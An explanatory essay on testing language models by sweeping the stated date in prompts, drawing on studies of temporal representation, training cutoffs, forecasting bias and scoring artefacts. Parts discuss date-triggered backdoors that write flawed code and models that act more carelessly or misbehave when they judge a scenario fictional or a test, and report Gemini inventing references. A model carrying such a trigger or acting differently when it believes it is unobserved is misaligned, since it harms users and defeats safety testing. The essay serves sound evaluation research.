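A tester who states a date wants the model to treat that date as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with a system prompt on a small OLMo 2 that they had trained on such prompts. The model usually named the stated year, but the year at which its tenses changed hardly moved. The targets ran from 1900 to 2250, but the tenses always changed between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the 351 targets could have matched. A version without this training named the right year about half the time, with an average error of nearly seven years, and its associative year matched the target in 1.4 percent of cases.

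Larger and newer models do not consistently do better. For each model, the table below gives the share of the 351 target years that each of its two current years matched exactly.

| Model | Declarative year matched (%) | Associative year matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
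| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100.0 | 53.3 |

Three of the Qwen models gave every stated year correctly, but the tenses of the 4B and 9B versions almost never followed the stated year. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the tenses followed the stated year more often than the answers did. The test requires an exact match, so an associative year of 2198 would count as a failure for a target of 2200. For these models, the percentages therefore don't show how far the tenses moved.

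These results make a flat response curve ambiguous. A drug trial will find no effect at any dose if the drug never reaches the organ it is meant to treat, even if it would work there. Similarly, suppose a tester runs the coding sweep from 2020 to 2029 and finds 14 percent of functions flawed in every year. The code may not depend on the date at all, or it may depend on something like the associative year, which the opening line left at 2024 in all ten runs. Asking the model what year it is would not distinguish these possibilities, because that checks only the declarative year.

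The ambiguity affects some backdoors more than others. A backdoor triggered by the characters "2027" could work at full strength even if the model still used verb tenses that fit 2024. But if a backdoor depended on the model's own estimate of the current date, changing the date in the prompt might not trigger it, and the response curve could be flat despite the backdoor.

Clues to the date may deliver an even smaller dose than a plain statement. Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year in their prompts with one of 29 events from 2010 to 2028, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The past tense dominated throughout, even for events that were still to come when training ended. If the models had recalled when each event took place, the present and future tenses should have become more likely for events near and after the cutoff. The four models tested had at most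 seven billion parameters, and larger ones may know the dates of events better. But a tester who uses such clues in an implied-date sweep cannot assume that they have the same effect as a numerical year.

The dose can also be partial, because a model may not fully believe the date in its prompt. The forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes questions put to Gemini 3 Pro when its prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026. The model's final answers were nearly always reasonable for that date. Its visible reasoning, however, described search results as simulated and the year as a possible "fictional setting", and in one case it planned to "frame the date as the present". A sweep that scored only the final answers would suggest that the model had accepted the date. But the model might still act as if the date were fictional where its behaviour depends on whether the situation is real,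 such as in how careful it is before it deletes a file.

### How far apart are two years inside a model?

Even when a date reaches the relevant part of a model, equal steps on the calendar may not be equal steps inside the model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, the points for the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve. According to *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), they follow calendar order almost exactly, with a rank correlation above 0.99 (1 would be perfect agreement).

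The statistics of ordinary text can produce such arrangements. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this kind of regularity makes simple word models arrange months in a circle and historical years along a smooth curve, and they find that large language models match the prediction.

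Models also use this ordering. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that controls tense. When they replaced a prompt's value along that direction with the value from a prompt about a different year, the tense usually changed to suit the new year. A randomly chosen direction had no such effect.

The years are ordered more clearly in some models and languages than in others. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a straight-line formula could recover the parts of a date from a model's internal numbers. Models with a better fit did better on questions about dates and times in English (a correlation of 0.77) and Chinese (0.75), but the link was very weak in Hausa (0.10). In Hausa, accuracy on date arithmetic depended much more on how badly the tokeniser, the program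 that cuts text into pieces for the model, had broken up the date. These correlations suggest, but don't prove, that the same stated date could be a weaker dose in one language or format than in another.

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured the spacing of years directly by asking 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model gave a million ratings. They subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance. As a control, they repeated the task with the word "number" in place of "year".

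They then compared the distances with three formulas. One takes the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, so that 10 and 20 are further apart than 500 and 510. Another counts how many digits have to change, so that 2028 and 2029 differ by one but 2029 and 2030 differ by two. The third measures each year from a reference year R, which the researchers set at 2025:

d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| | if i and j are on the same side of R, and

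d(i, j) = | log|R − i| + log|R − j| | if they are on opposite sides.

The years 2005 and 2015 are 20 and 10 years before the reference year, 2025. With natural logarithms, the distance between them is log 20 − log 10, or about 0.69. The years 1815 and 1825 are also ten years apart, but they are 210 and 200 years before the reference, so their distance is log 210 − log 200, or about 0.05. A ten-year gap therefore counts about 14 times as much in the recent pair as in the older one. The formula fails near the reference year. It has no value for 2025, because zero has no logarithm, and it gives 2024 and 2026 a distance of zero, because both are one year from the reference.

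For numbers, the plain logarithm fitted best in nine of the 12 models. For years, the reference formula fitted best in six, including GPT-4o and the largest Llama and Qwen models. In GPT-4o it explained 54 percent of the variation, against 45 percent for the plain logarithm. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models spontaneously form a reference year and compress time on both sides of it. The evidence for this is mixed. In eight of the 12 models, the reference formula fitted plain numbers better than years, probably because pairs on opposite sides of 2025 also tend to be far apart as numbers. It beat the plain logarithm on years mainly because the plain logarithm fitted years worse than numbers. Counting changed digits fitted best in two models, by a narrow margin, so how a year is written may also contribute to its dose.

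The choice of 2025 as the reference year is another weak point. Li and colleagues fixed it because fitting it would have mixed the sense of time with other properties of the digits. They also estimated the reference year by finding where neighbouring years seemed least alike. The result was fairly clear for only five models, and always earlier than 2025: 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen 2.5 14B, 2020 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o.

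Activity inside the models shows a similar pattern. In the ten open models, the researchers looked for neurons (individual computing units) that were consistently more active for "Year:" than for "Number:" followed by the same digits. They then averaged the activity of the 1,000 neurons that showed this difference most strongly. In several models, especially the larger ones, average activity was lowest near the reference year and rose towards both the past and the future, forming a rough V. The rise gradually levelled off with distance from the reference year. The best fit came from one layer of Qwen 2.5 72B, where the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76 percent of the variation for past years. Because that layer had the best fit of all the model's layers, the figure overstates how well the logarithmic relationship holds in general.

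Logarithmic compression would change the expected shape of a gradient. Suppose the share of flawed functions rises from 14 percent in 2026 to 60 percent in 2029, in proportion to the logarithm of the years since 2025. The rates for the four years would be 14, 37, 50 and 60 percent. Half of the rise comes in the first year and the rest over the next two, so compression alone produces a curve that starts steeply, but not a step. With a reference year of 2022, the rates would be 14, 32, 47 and 60 percent, which is closer to a straight line.

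Most models also rated two future years as more alike than two past years. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for comparison. They suggest that future years look alike because few documents describe distinct events in them. In a sweep that runs well past the cutoff, the later dates may therefore be nearly equal doses. A curve could be level from 2030 to 2039 because the model barely distinguishes those years.

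The spacing can also depend on the question. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) gave models short texts that linked three people to three days of the year. When the question was who came first, the dates formed a circle inside the model by the end of the prompt, with December next to January. The same dates formed a separate cluster for each season when the question was who was born in spring. Adding noise to the directions that held these shapes reduced the models' accuracy, while the same noise in small random sets of directions had no detectable effect.

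With the second question, the model could represent 28 February and 1 March as far apart, and 1 March and 30 April as close together. In a coding task where it matters whether some rule is in force, the model could likewise sort years into "before" and "after". The dose would then have only two values, however many dates the tester tried.

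## Why do models with no backdoor change sharply at a date?

A model with no backdoor may treat dates before and after a certain point differently because the task requires it. Its responses may also change sharply because its training data runs out, because it treats a late date as implausible, or because it mentions events associated with a particular date. Each of these changes tends to occur around a different date, so a tester can compare those dates with where the response curve jumps.

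### Rules that take effect on a date

Suppose someone born on 1 July 2008 asks a model whether they may vote today, in a country where the voting age is 18. The correct answer is no on 30 June 2026 and yes on 1 July 2026. If b is the date of birth and d is the stated date, the rule is:

answer = yes if d ≥ b + 18 years, and no otherwise.

A model that applies this rule perfectly answers yes 0 percent of the time up to 30 June and 100 percent of the time from 1 July. This step is correct because the person gains the right to vote on a single day, even though their age rises steadily. If the model answered yes 20 percent of the time in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 80 percent in early 2026, the gradual change would be a fault, because many 15-, 16- and 17-year-olds would get the wrong answer.

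The rule also determines where the step falls. In a sweep that uses 3 May of each year, as the coding sweep does, the person is 17 in 2026 and 18 in 2027, so the answer changes between those two years. If the sweep used 3 September, the answer would change between 2025 and 2026. Changing the person's date of birth should move the step by the same amount.

Many tasks contain a less visible rule of this kind. A project's notes might include a requirement to use a new login system from 1 January 2027. A model that reads the notes should write different code for May 2027 than for May 2026. If the new system needs a type of database query that the model often gets wrong, the share of flawed functions will jump between those dates, even though nobody wanted flawed code.

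A rule can produce a step at a date after the training cutoff, because the voting question needs only arithmetic and a law may appear in the training data years before it takes effect. But a model cannot respond to a rule it has never encountered. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from workplace safety. Regulations of February 2024 set the European Union's limit for lead in workers' blood at 15 micrograms per decilitre. The researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether that level called for action. The model, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, relied on older and less protective American thresholds. Its answers would probably stay the same in a stated-date sweep across February 2024, although the right advice for a European worker changes.

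Models also follow the rules they do know imperfectly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at some earlier date. They used three sets of questions:

- 675 questions concerned facts that change, such as who is president of the United States.
- 303 concerned words whose meaning has changed. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
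- 689 concerned the consequences of later events. With a cutoff in 2018, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should know nothing of the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

The instruction worked on about 82.5 percent of the first set, 70.0 percent of the second and 19.2 percent of the third. The researchers counted a success when the model changed its answer about a fact or a consequence, or when its definition of a word moved closer to the older meaning.

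Models that reason at length before answering did much better on consequences. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3 percent and OpenAI's o3 on 47.8 percent, compared with 15.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.4 percent for GPT-4o. The same historical event could therefore produce a large step in one model's response and a barely visible one in another's. However, the experiment varied the cutoff that models were asked to pretend they had, and stating a date may work differently.

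In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, using only events whose year the model could name. They repeated each question with pretended cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The correct answer was always no, so a perfect model would have scored 100 percent at every distance. With a basic instruction, Llama 3.3 70B scored 67.3 percent when the cutoff was in the year of the event, and its score rose unevenly to 74.9 percent at nine years. When the model was told to restate its cutoff and recall some relevant dated facts before answering, it scored 91.0 and 89.2 percent at those two distances. The rise under the basic instruction came from mistakes, which were most common when the event was close to the cutoff, and the better prompt almost removed it.

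### Where the training data runs out

Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench to find a model's training cutoff by asking it about dated events. They took about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used DeepSeek-V3 to draft some 8,400 questions from them. They then selected 1,713 questions by hand, about seven for each week, whose answers were hard to predict before the news came out, such as the date a particular actor died.

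The prompt included instructions not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 then scored every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (kappas of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers put the scores in order of event date and looked for changepoints with an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). It divides a series into stretches and treats each as level. It chooses the division that minimises

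total misfit + β × number of changepoints,

where β is a penalty that discourages unnecessary divisions. A common measure of misfit is the squared distance of each score from the average of its stretch. For the six scores 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, a single stretch has an average of 1 and a misfit of 6, while two stretches of three have no misfit at all. With a penalty of 1, the algorithm therefore places a changepoint in the middle.

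A changepoint method would place a changepoint in the middle of the steady decline 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0, because splitting the series there lowers the misfit from 2.8 to 0.64. A changepoint shows that the average has shifted, but the shift may be gradual.

Four of the models illustrate the range of results:

| Model | Changepoints | Cutoff given by the developer | Refusals before the first changepoint (%) | Refusals after the last changepoint (%) |
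|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024, January 2025 | November 2024 | 6.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | February 2023, December 2024 | January 2025 | 28.7 | 95.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | September 2023 | July 2024 | 5.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | January 2024 | August 2024 | 0.4 | 12.6 |

Grok-4's scores come closest to falling in a single step. Its average score was 1.67 out of 2 for events from early 2021 to November 2024. Its two changepoints are about six weeks apart, so on a yearly axis the whole fall would appear to happen at once.

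Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training data may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a more limited selection of later text. But in their results, at least 12 models from nine companies have their first changepoint in February 2023, which makes this explanation less certain. Nine companies are unlikely to have all stopped collecting data in the same month, so the cause may be the questions, or a change in the web text they all use.

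The height of the step depends partly on how the developer trained the model to respond when it doesn't know an answer. After the last changepoint, refusal rates ranged from 13 percent in Gemma 3 4B to 99 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The step is large in refusals if a model has learned to decline, but appears in wrong answers if it keeps guessing. Some guesses are right, because some questions, such as who won a tennis match, have only two possible answers. One model that kept answering got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff.

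LLMLagBench varies the date its questions are about, and its prompt gives no present date. The steps in its results occur because the model has facts about one month but not about another. In a sweep that varies the stated present date, the model has the same facts at every point on the curve.

The cutoff can still produce a step in a stated-date sweep if the model compares the stated date with its own cutoff. Suppose a model with a cutoff of June 2026 recommends specific library versions when the stated date is before its cutoff, but recommends checking for a newer release when the date is later. The cutoff falls between the sweep's 2026 prompt, dated 3 May, and its 2027 prompt, so even without a backdoor, the model's responses would change between the same two years as the suspicious change in the coding sweep.

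The cutoff stated in the prompt may matter as much as the real one. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when President Biden met President Xi in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting, which was consistent with its official cutoff of October 2023. When a system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the same model correctly answered 15 November. It may have guessed, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October. But if it did know, its first answer reflected a learned limit on what to say, which one line in the prompt moved. If a model's chat template prints a cutoff beside the date, its responses could change sharply at that printed cutoff.

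A tester checking whether a step lies at the cutoff should therefore allow some margin. For GPT-OSS-120B, the changepoint is ten months earlier than OpenAI's stated cutoff, and the model's self-reported cutoff is September 2021. For open models, testers can also estimate the cutoff from verb tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this, and their estimates came within a year of the stated cutoff on average.

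### Dates that a model does not believe

A model that treats the stated date as implausible can treat the conversation as fiction, a prediction exercise or a test. If its behaviour depends on whether it treats the situation as real, a small change in the date could switch it from real to unreal and change several behaviours together. This change should occur soon after the latest date that the model treats as the present, which is usually near its training cutoff.

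Gemini 3's conversation with Andrej Karpathy in November 2025 is the best-known example. According to Digital Watch, the offline model accused him of trickery and gaslighting when he told it the year. Once it had live information, it expressed astonishment and apologised.

Other users have reported similar behaviour. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users report that the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in Google's consumer app but kept giving the year as 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One of them explains that the app has tools for looking up the date. In another post, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes having a coding tool convert a website to Markdown. The tool offered to add references but invented every link, then generated an explanation that it had treated 2026 as being in the future. The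 same user got several current, good-quality links from the consumer app.

Gemini 3 Pro also linked the date to being tested in the February 2026 conversations mentioned earlier. When the user asked about a recent event involving the American vice president, the model wrote in its visible reasoning that this might be a test of how it handled information from the future, and it took the explicit date in its prompt as further evidence.

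These reports are anecdotal. People publish the conversations that surprise them, and none of these users counted how often the behaviour occurred or tried a series of dates. The reports make a sharp change near the cutoff plausible but don't show one. They cover Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and an unidentified version of Gemini Pro, so it is unclear whether newer models still do this. The contrast between the app and the developer tools suggests that the behaviour could differ between products built on the same model.

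Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives firmer evidence that the model sometimes recognised artificial settings. In one example, the test environment put the time at 6 a.m. on 22 November 2024, but an email the model had just sent was timestamped 8 a.m. The model's reasoning suggested that this mismatch might be a "simulation artifact" or its own misreading, and it then carried on with the task. It did not question the year. Google looked for cases in which the model deliberately underperformed because it suspected a test, and found none.

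A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse as a result. *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, cites evidence from Anthropic that a Claude Opus model misbehaves less often when it mentions that it may be in a test. When researchers intervened inside the model to make such remarks rarer, it misbehaved more. But the post also describes models that took harmful actions while clearly reasoning that the scenario was simulated or fictional. These models may have been less careful because they believed no real people were involved.

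A step of this kind can matter for safety even though nobody planted it, so ruling out a backdoor is not enough to show that a model is safe to release. For example, a model might ask for permission before deleting files in 90 percent of runs dated up to 2025, but in only 40 percent of runs dated later, because it treats the later files as imaginary. A safety test built from old files with old timestamps would measure the 90 percent rate, but real users would mostly get the 40 percent rate because people use a model after its training has ended. The model would pass its test and then behave worse in use, as an attacker with a date-triggered backdoor would want.

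### Dates that bring their own context

A date can also change an answer when the task contains no rule about dates and the model accepts the date as genuine. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) studies this in economic forecasting. Economists often test a language model's forecasts against past data, but the model may already have learned in training what happened next. Telling it to ignore everything after a certain date may not stop it from using that knowledge.

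Eliseev and Seleznev gave models three figures for the American economy: the central bank's interest rate, economic growth and inflation. They asked the models to forecast one of the three a year ahead. One prompt gave the real date of the figures, such as 15 May 2005, and another gave the same figures with the date 15 February 2030. A model that relied only on the figures and general economic principles should make the same forecasts in both cases.

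The researchers ran two versions of the comparison. In Fake Date Test I, both prompts told the model to use only knowledge from at least three years before the real date. This tests for lookahead bias, the use of information from after the permitted period. In Fake Date Test II, both prompts allowed knowledge up to the real date. This also detects context bias, which arises because the model has a lot of information about the world around a real past date but none about the world of 2030.

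They tested three open models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. For each date and each variable, they collected 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one. They measured the difference between the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of forecasts at or below x in each set. D is 0 if the two sets have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap. To find out whether chance could explain a given D, the researchers shuffled the forecasts between the two sets 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled sets differed at least as much.

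No model passed either test for any of the three variables. Testing 80 dates makes a small p-value more likely to occur by chance, so the researchers multiplied the smallest p-value by 80. In the first test, the corrected value was still at most 0.008 for every model and variable. Running more shuffles for November 2008 lowered this limit to 0.00008.

Those values measure how strong the evidence is. The size of the effect varied widely from date to date, and the largest differences came around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Given the figures for November 2008, all three models forecast lower interest rates, inflation and growth under the real date than under 2030. Given figures from 2010 to 2012, they almost always forecast interest rates close to zero under the real date, and often forecast higher rates under the fake one. Given the figures for May 2021, they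 forecast faster growth under the real date.

To find out why, the researchers read answers for November 2008 and May 2021, 20 for each combination of model, variable and date. The 2008 figures showed growth of 0.8 percent and inflation of 3.7 percent. The models usually treated these figures as the start of a recession when given the real date, but expressed more concern about inflation when given 2030 as the date. In the second test, one of Qwen3's forecasts dated August 2008 even mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

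The date therefore gave the model information that the figures did not contain. Eliseev and Seleznev warn that failing a test does not prove lookahead bias. For example, a model might have mistaken the forecast date for the date after which it should ignore all information. Either explanation would account for the date's effect on the forecasts without a backdoor.

Comparing a past date with 2030 can't show whether the change between them is a step. A further check in the same study comes closer because it sweeps through many stated dates. The researchers took economic figures from five past dates, told the models to use no knowledge from after 15 August 2025, and moved the stated date forward one quarter at a time from August 2025 to November 2035. They compared the forecasts for each stated date with those for 15 February 2030.

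Most of the differences were small. The researchers picked out combinations of model, variable and set of figures for which at least 10 percent of the dates from August 2028 on gave a p-value of 0.001 or less. Kimi-K2 had none out of 15, DeepSeek-V3.1 had three and Qwen3 had seven. In most of these, the results varied much less among the dates in the sweep than between the real date and 2030.

Some of Qwen3's growth forecasts followed the seasons. With the figures for August 2013, its forecasts dated February 2026, 2027 and 2028 were not clearly different from those dated February 2030 (p-values between 0.11 and 0.23), but its forecasts dated May, August and November of the same three years all were (p-values below 0.001). Testing only 15 February of each year would have shown a nearly level response over this period, while a change from 15 February to 15 May would have looked like an effect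 of the date. Large differences between real and fake dates remained when the researchers matched their months, so the seasons explain only part of Qwen3's result.

If a model's response depends on what it remembers about a date, it should change most sharply where a well-known event begins or ends, and only in tasks that the event affects. For example, a model's advice about booking a conference hall might change abruptly between January and April 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Remembered events would not explain a sharp change between 2031 and 2032 well, because the training data contains no events from those years.

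## How should a sweep be run and analysed, and can the measurement create the step?

A response curve depends partly on how the tester collects and scores the answers. A preference that changes gradually with the date can look like a step if the model always gives its most likely answer, if the scoring is all-or-nothing, or if the dates are too far apart to show the gradual change.

### How a smooth tendency becomes a step

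Suppose a model has to choose between a safe and an unsafe database query, and its probability of choosing the unsafe one follows a logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))).

Here t is the stated date in years, t₀ is the date at which the probability reaches 50 percent, and k is the steepness. The curve passes 10 percent at t₀ − (ln 9)/k and 90 percent at t₀ + (ln 9)/k, so it takes 2(ln 9)/k, or about 4.39/k years, to rise from one to the other. With k = 1, the rise takes about 4.4 years, and a yearly sweep would include several intermediate values. With k = 10, it takes about five months. If t₀ fell halfway between two dates in the yearly sweep, the tester would record about 1 percent at the first and 99 percent at the second.

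Yearly spacing also hides short-term fluctuations. Schultz (2024), in *Profanity Patterns*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat a swear word eight times and counted how often it complied, with 100 attempts per date. Within a single week of July 2024, the rate ranged from about 30 to 90 percent. The standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points, so chance does not explain that range. A yearly sweep that tested one day of that week would have reported that day's rate as the value for 2024.

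When Schultz extended the test to every day over three years, the raw curve was so volatile that he plotted 15-day averages. Averaging causes the opposite error by making an overnight change look like a 15-day slope.

Schultz chose eight repetitions because that number put the rate near 50 percent, where a logistic curve is steepest. A shift in preference that raises a rate from 50 to 60 percent would raise a rate of 5 percent to only about 7 percent. Prompts with rates near 50 percent therefore make a sweep more sensitive, but they also exaggerate how much the date matters for ordinary prompts.

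Decoding, the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities, can sharpen a curve further. Many systems have a setting called temperature, T, which divides the model's raw scores before the system converts them to probabilities. For the two-way choice above, this replaces k with k/T, so the width becomes 4.39T/k years. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the more likely option and the width shrinks to zero. The table shows this effect on a preference that changes by only ten points over four dates.

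| Unsafe queries (%) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 45 | 49 | 51 | 55 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 27 | 45 | 55 | 73 |
| Always the likelier option | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The bottom row is a perfect step between 2026 and 2027, although the underlying preference moved by two points between those years.

Real models change their answers mainly where the choice is close. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers that stayed the same on every date in 2024 with answers that changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the chosen answer was 84 percent for answers that stayed the same and 42 percent for those that changed. The gap was much smaller in Gemma 3 4B (99 and 89 percent), so a high probability does not guarantee a stable answer.

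Taking the most likely answer is less misleading when there are many prompts, because prompts that switch in different years average out to a gradual curve. A false step appears only when there are very few prompts or when they all switch at about the same date. A tester can see which has happened by plotting each prompt separately.

Scoring can also steepen a curve. Suppose a model passes a test only if it succeeds on all five attempts. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of p gives a pass rate of p⁵, so a rise in the success rate from 80 to 90 percent appears as a rise in the pass rate from 33 to 59 percent.

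The coding sweep could contain a similar effect. Suppose each function makes five database queries, each independently unsafe with probability q, and the tester calls the function flawed if any of them is unsafe. The share of flawed functions is then 1 − (1 − q)⁵, so the jump from 14 to 60 percent would correspond to a rise in q from about 3 to 17 percent. The date would still have a sudden effect, but the rise would be about 14 percentage points per query rather than 46 per function. A cutoff at 50 percent can turn a gradient into a true step, but a smooth formula like this one can only make the gradient steeper.

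### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had the same argument about model size. Some abilities, such as adding four-digit numbers, were absent in small models and seemed to appear suddenly in large ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the apparent jump came mainly from how the models were scored.

They supposed that a model with N parameters gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability

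p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

where c is positive and α is negative, so that p rises smoothly with N. If an answer has L tokens and earns a point only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly p(N)^L. On a long answer, this stays near zero for small models and then shoots up. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p(N)), follows p in a straight line and shows no such jump.

When they then rescored the same arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden improvement became gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92 percent of the abilities that earlier researchers had labeled emergent.

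Later work found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored them on two multiple-choice tests by accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities. It reports that all three scores began to improve abruptly once the models' training error fell below a certain level.

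Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also question whether counting wrong tokens is a fair measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. A score may be smoother because it measures something less relevant.

Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2026) that partly reconciles the two sides. Zhao's group trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting points. Near the critical size, each model had either learned the task or not, while the share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. The two groups remained visible under a continuous score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also accepts the warning about scoring but still finds abrupt changes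 inside small models during training.

These studies vary the model's size or training, while a date sweep keeps the same weights, but the point about scoring applies to both. If a step disappears when the tester switches to a continuous score, the original score probably created it, but if the step remains, all-or-nothing scoring is a much less likely explanation. Zhao's result also suggests plotting the whole distribution of scores at each date, because an average of 50 percent can come from prompts that all score near 50 or from an even split between scores near 0 and near 100.

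### Recording probabilities and graded scores

The simplest remedy is to record the model's probability for each option as well as the option it picks. Probabilities of 45, 49, 51 and 55 percent, for example, become 0, 0, 100 and 100 if the tester records only the most likely answer. Recording probabilities also avoids the randomness of sampling, so the tester doesn't have to choose between a noisy curve and an artificially sharp one.

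A sweep needs to measure the probability of the behaviour being studied. Zahran and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B lost 18.8 points on a knowledge test when its prompt gave the date as 25 February 1941. When they instead told the model to answer directly and compared the probabilities of the answer letters, the loss was 5.2 points. With the 1941 date, the model mostly still knew the answers but often refused to give them, and the letter comparison did not allow refusals. The smaller loss is therefore the better measure of the model's knowledge, while the larger better reflects what users would experience.

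A long output such as code has no single probability to read. The tester can instead sample many answers at an ordinary temperature and count the flaws, or grade each answer by the number or severity of its unsafe queries. The tester can also supply the beginning of a function, up to the point where safe and unsafe versions diverge, and compare the probabilities of the two continuations. This works only if the service returns those probabilities, and the model might never have written that beginning itself.

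Longer outputs also give a date more chances to alter the result, because a small change in an early word can change the rest of the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's scores on its best and worst dates differed by 2.5 points on average when they read multiple-choice answers from probabilities, and by 7.8 points on mathematics problems that the models solved step by step. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering the multiple-choice questions increased the variation.

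### Prompts, order and hidden dates

A sweep needs many different prompts, because 200 answers to one prompt show only how the model responds to that prompt. It should also use the same prompts at every date. If the 2027 prompts were harder than the 2026 ones, the difference in difficulty would look like an effect of the date.

Using the same prompts also allows a more precise comparison. McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose results differ between the two dates, and compares how many change from sound to flawed with how many change from flawed to sound. If the date has no systematic effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In one of Zahran and colleagues' comparisons, 36 items went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The chance of a split at least that uneven in 37 tosses is about 5.5 in 10 billion. In another, nine items changed one way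 and 17 the other, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 17 percent of the time.

A response curve can stay level while many individual items switch between right and wrong, because the switches can cancel out, so it is useful to count them. In the same study, a median of 6.6 percent of items switched when one ordinary date from 2024 to 2026 was replaced with another, while overall accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points.

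The tester also needs to know how often answers change when the date stays the same. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by one day flipped a median of 4.3 percent of items, while changing only the batch size, the number of prompts the computer processes together, flipped 4.2 percent. On a test of whether models wrongly refuse safe requests, different dates changed 10 to 14 percent of two reasoning models' results, but rerunning the same date with the prompts batched in a different order changed 8 to 9 percent. Without that rerun, a tester might have blamed the date for all the changes.

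Testing the dates in random order guards against changes in the service during the sweep, and repeating one date at the beginning and end can reveal such changes. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 over seven days, they ran each of three tests twice a day, and the two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. This made it likely that the differences between days came from the date the provider had inserted.

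Stating a date in the prompt does not remove one that the provider has inserted. Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, 15 August 2025. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an inserted date when they used Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, although Qwen3's own chat template contains no date.

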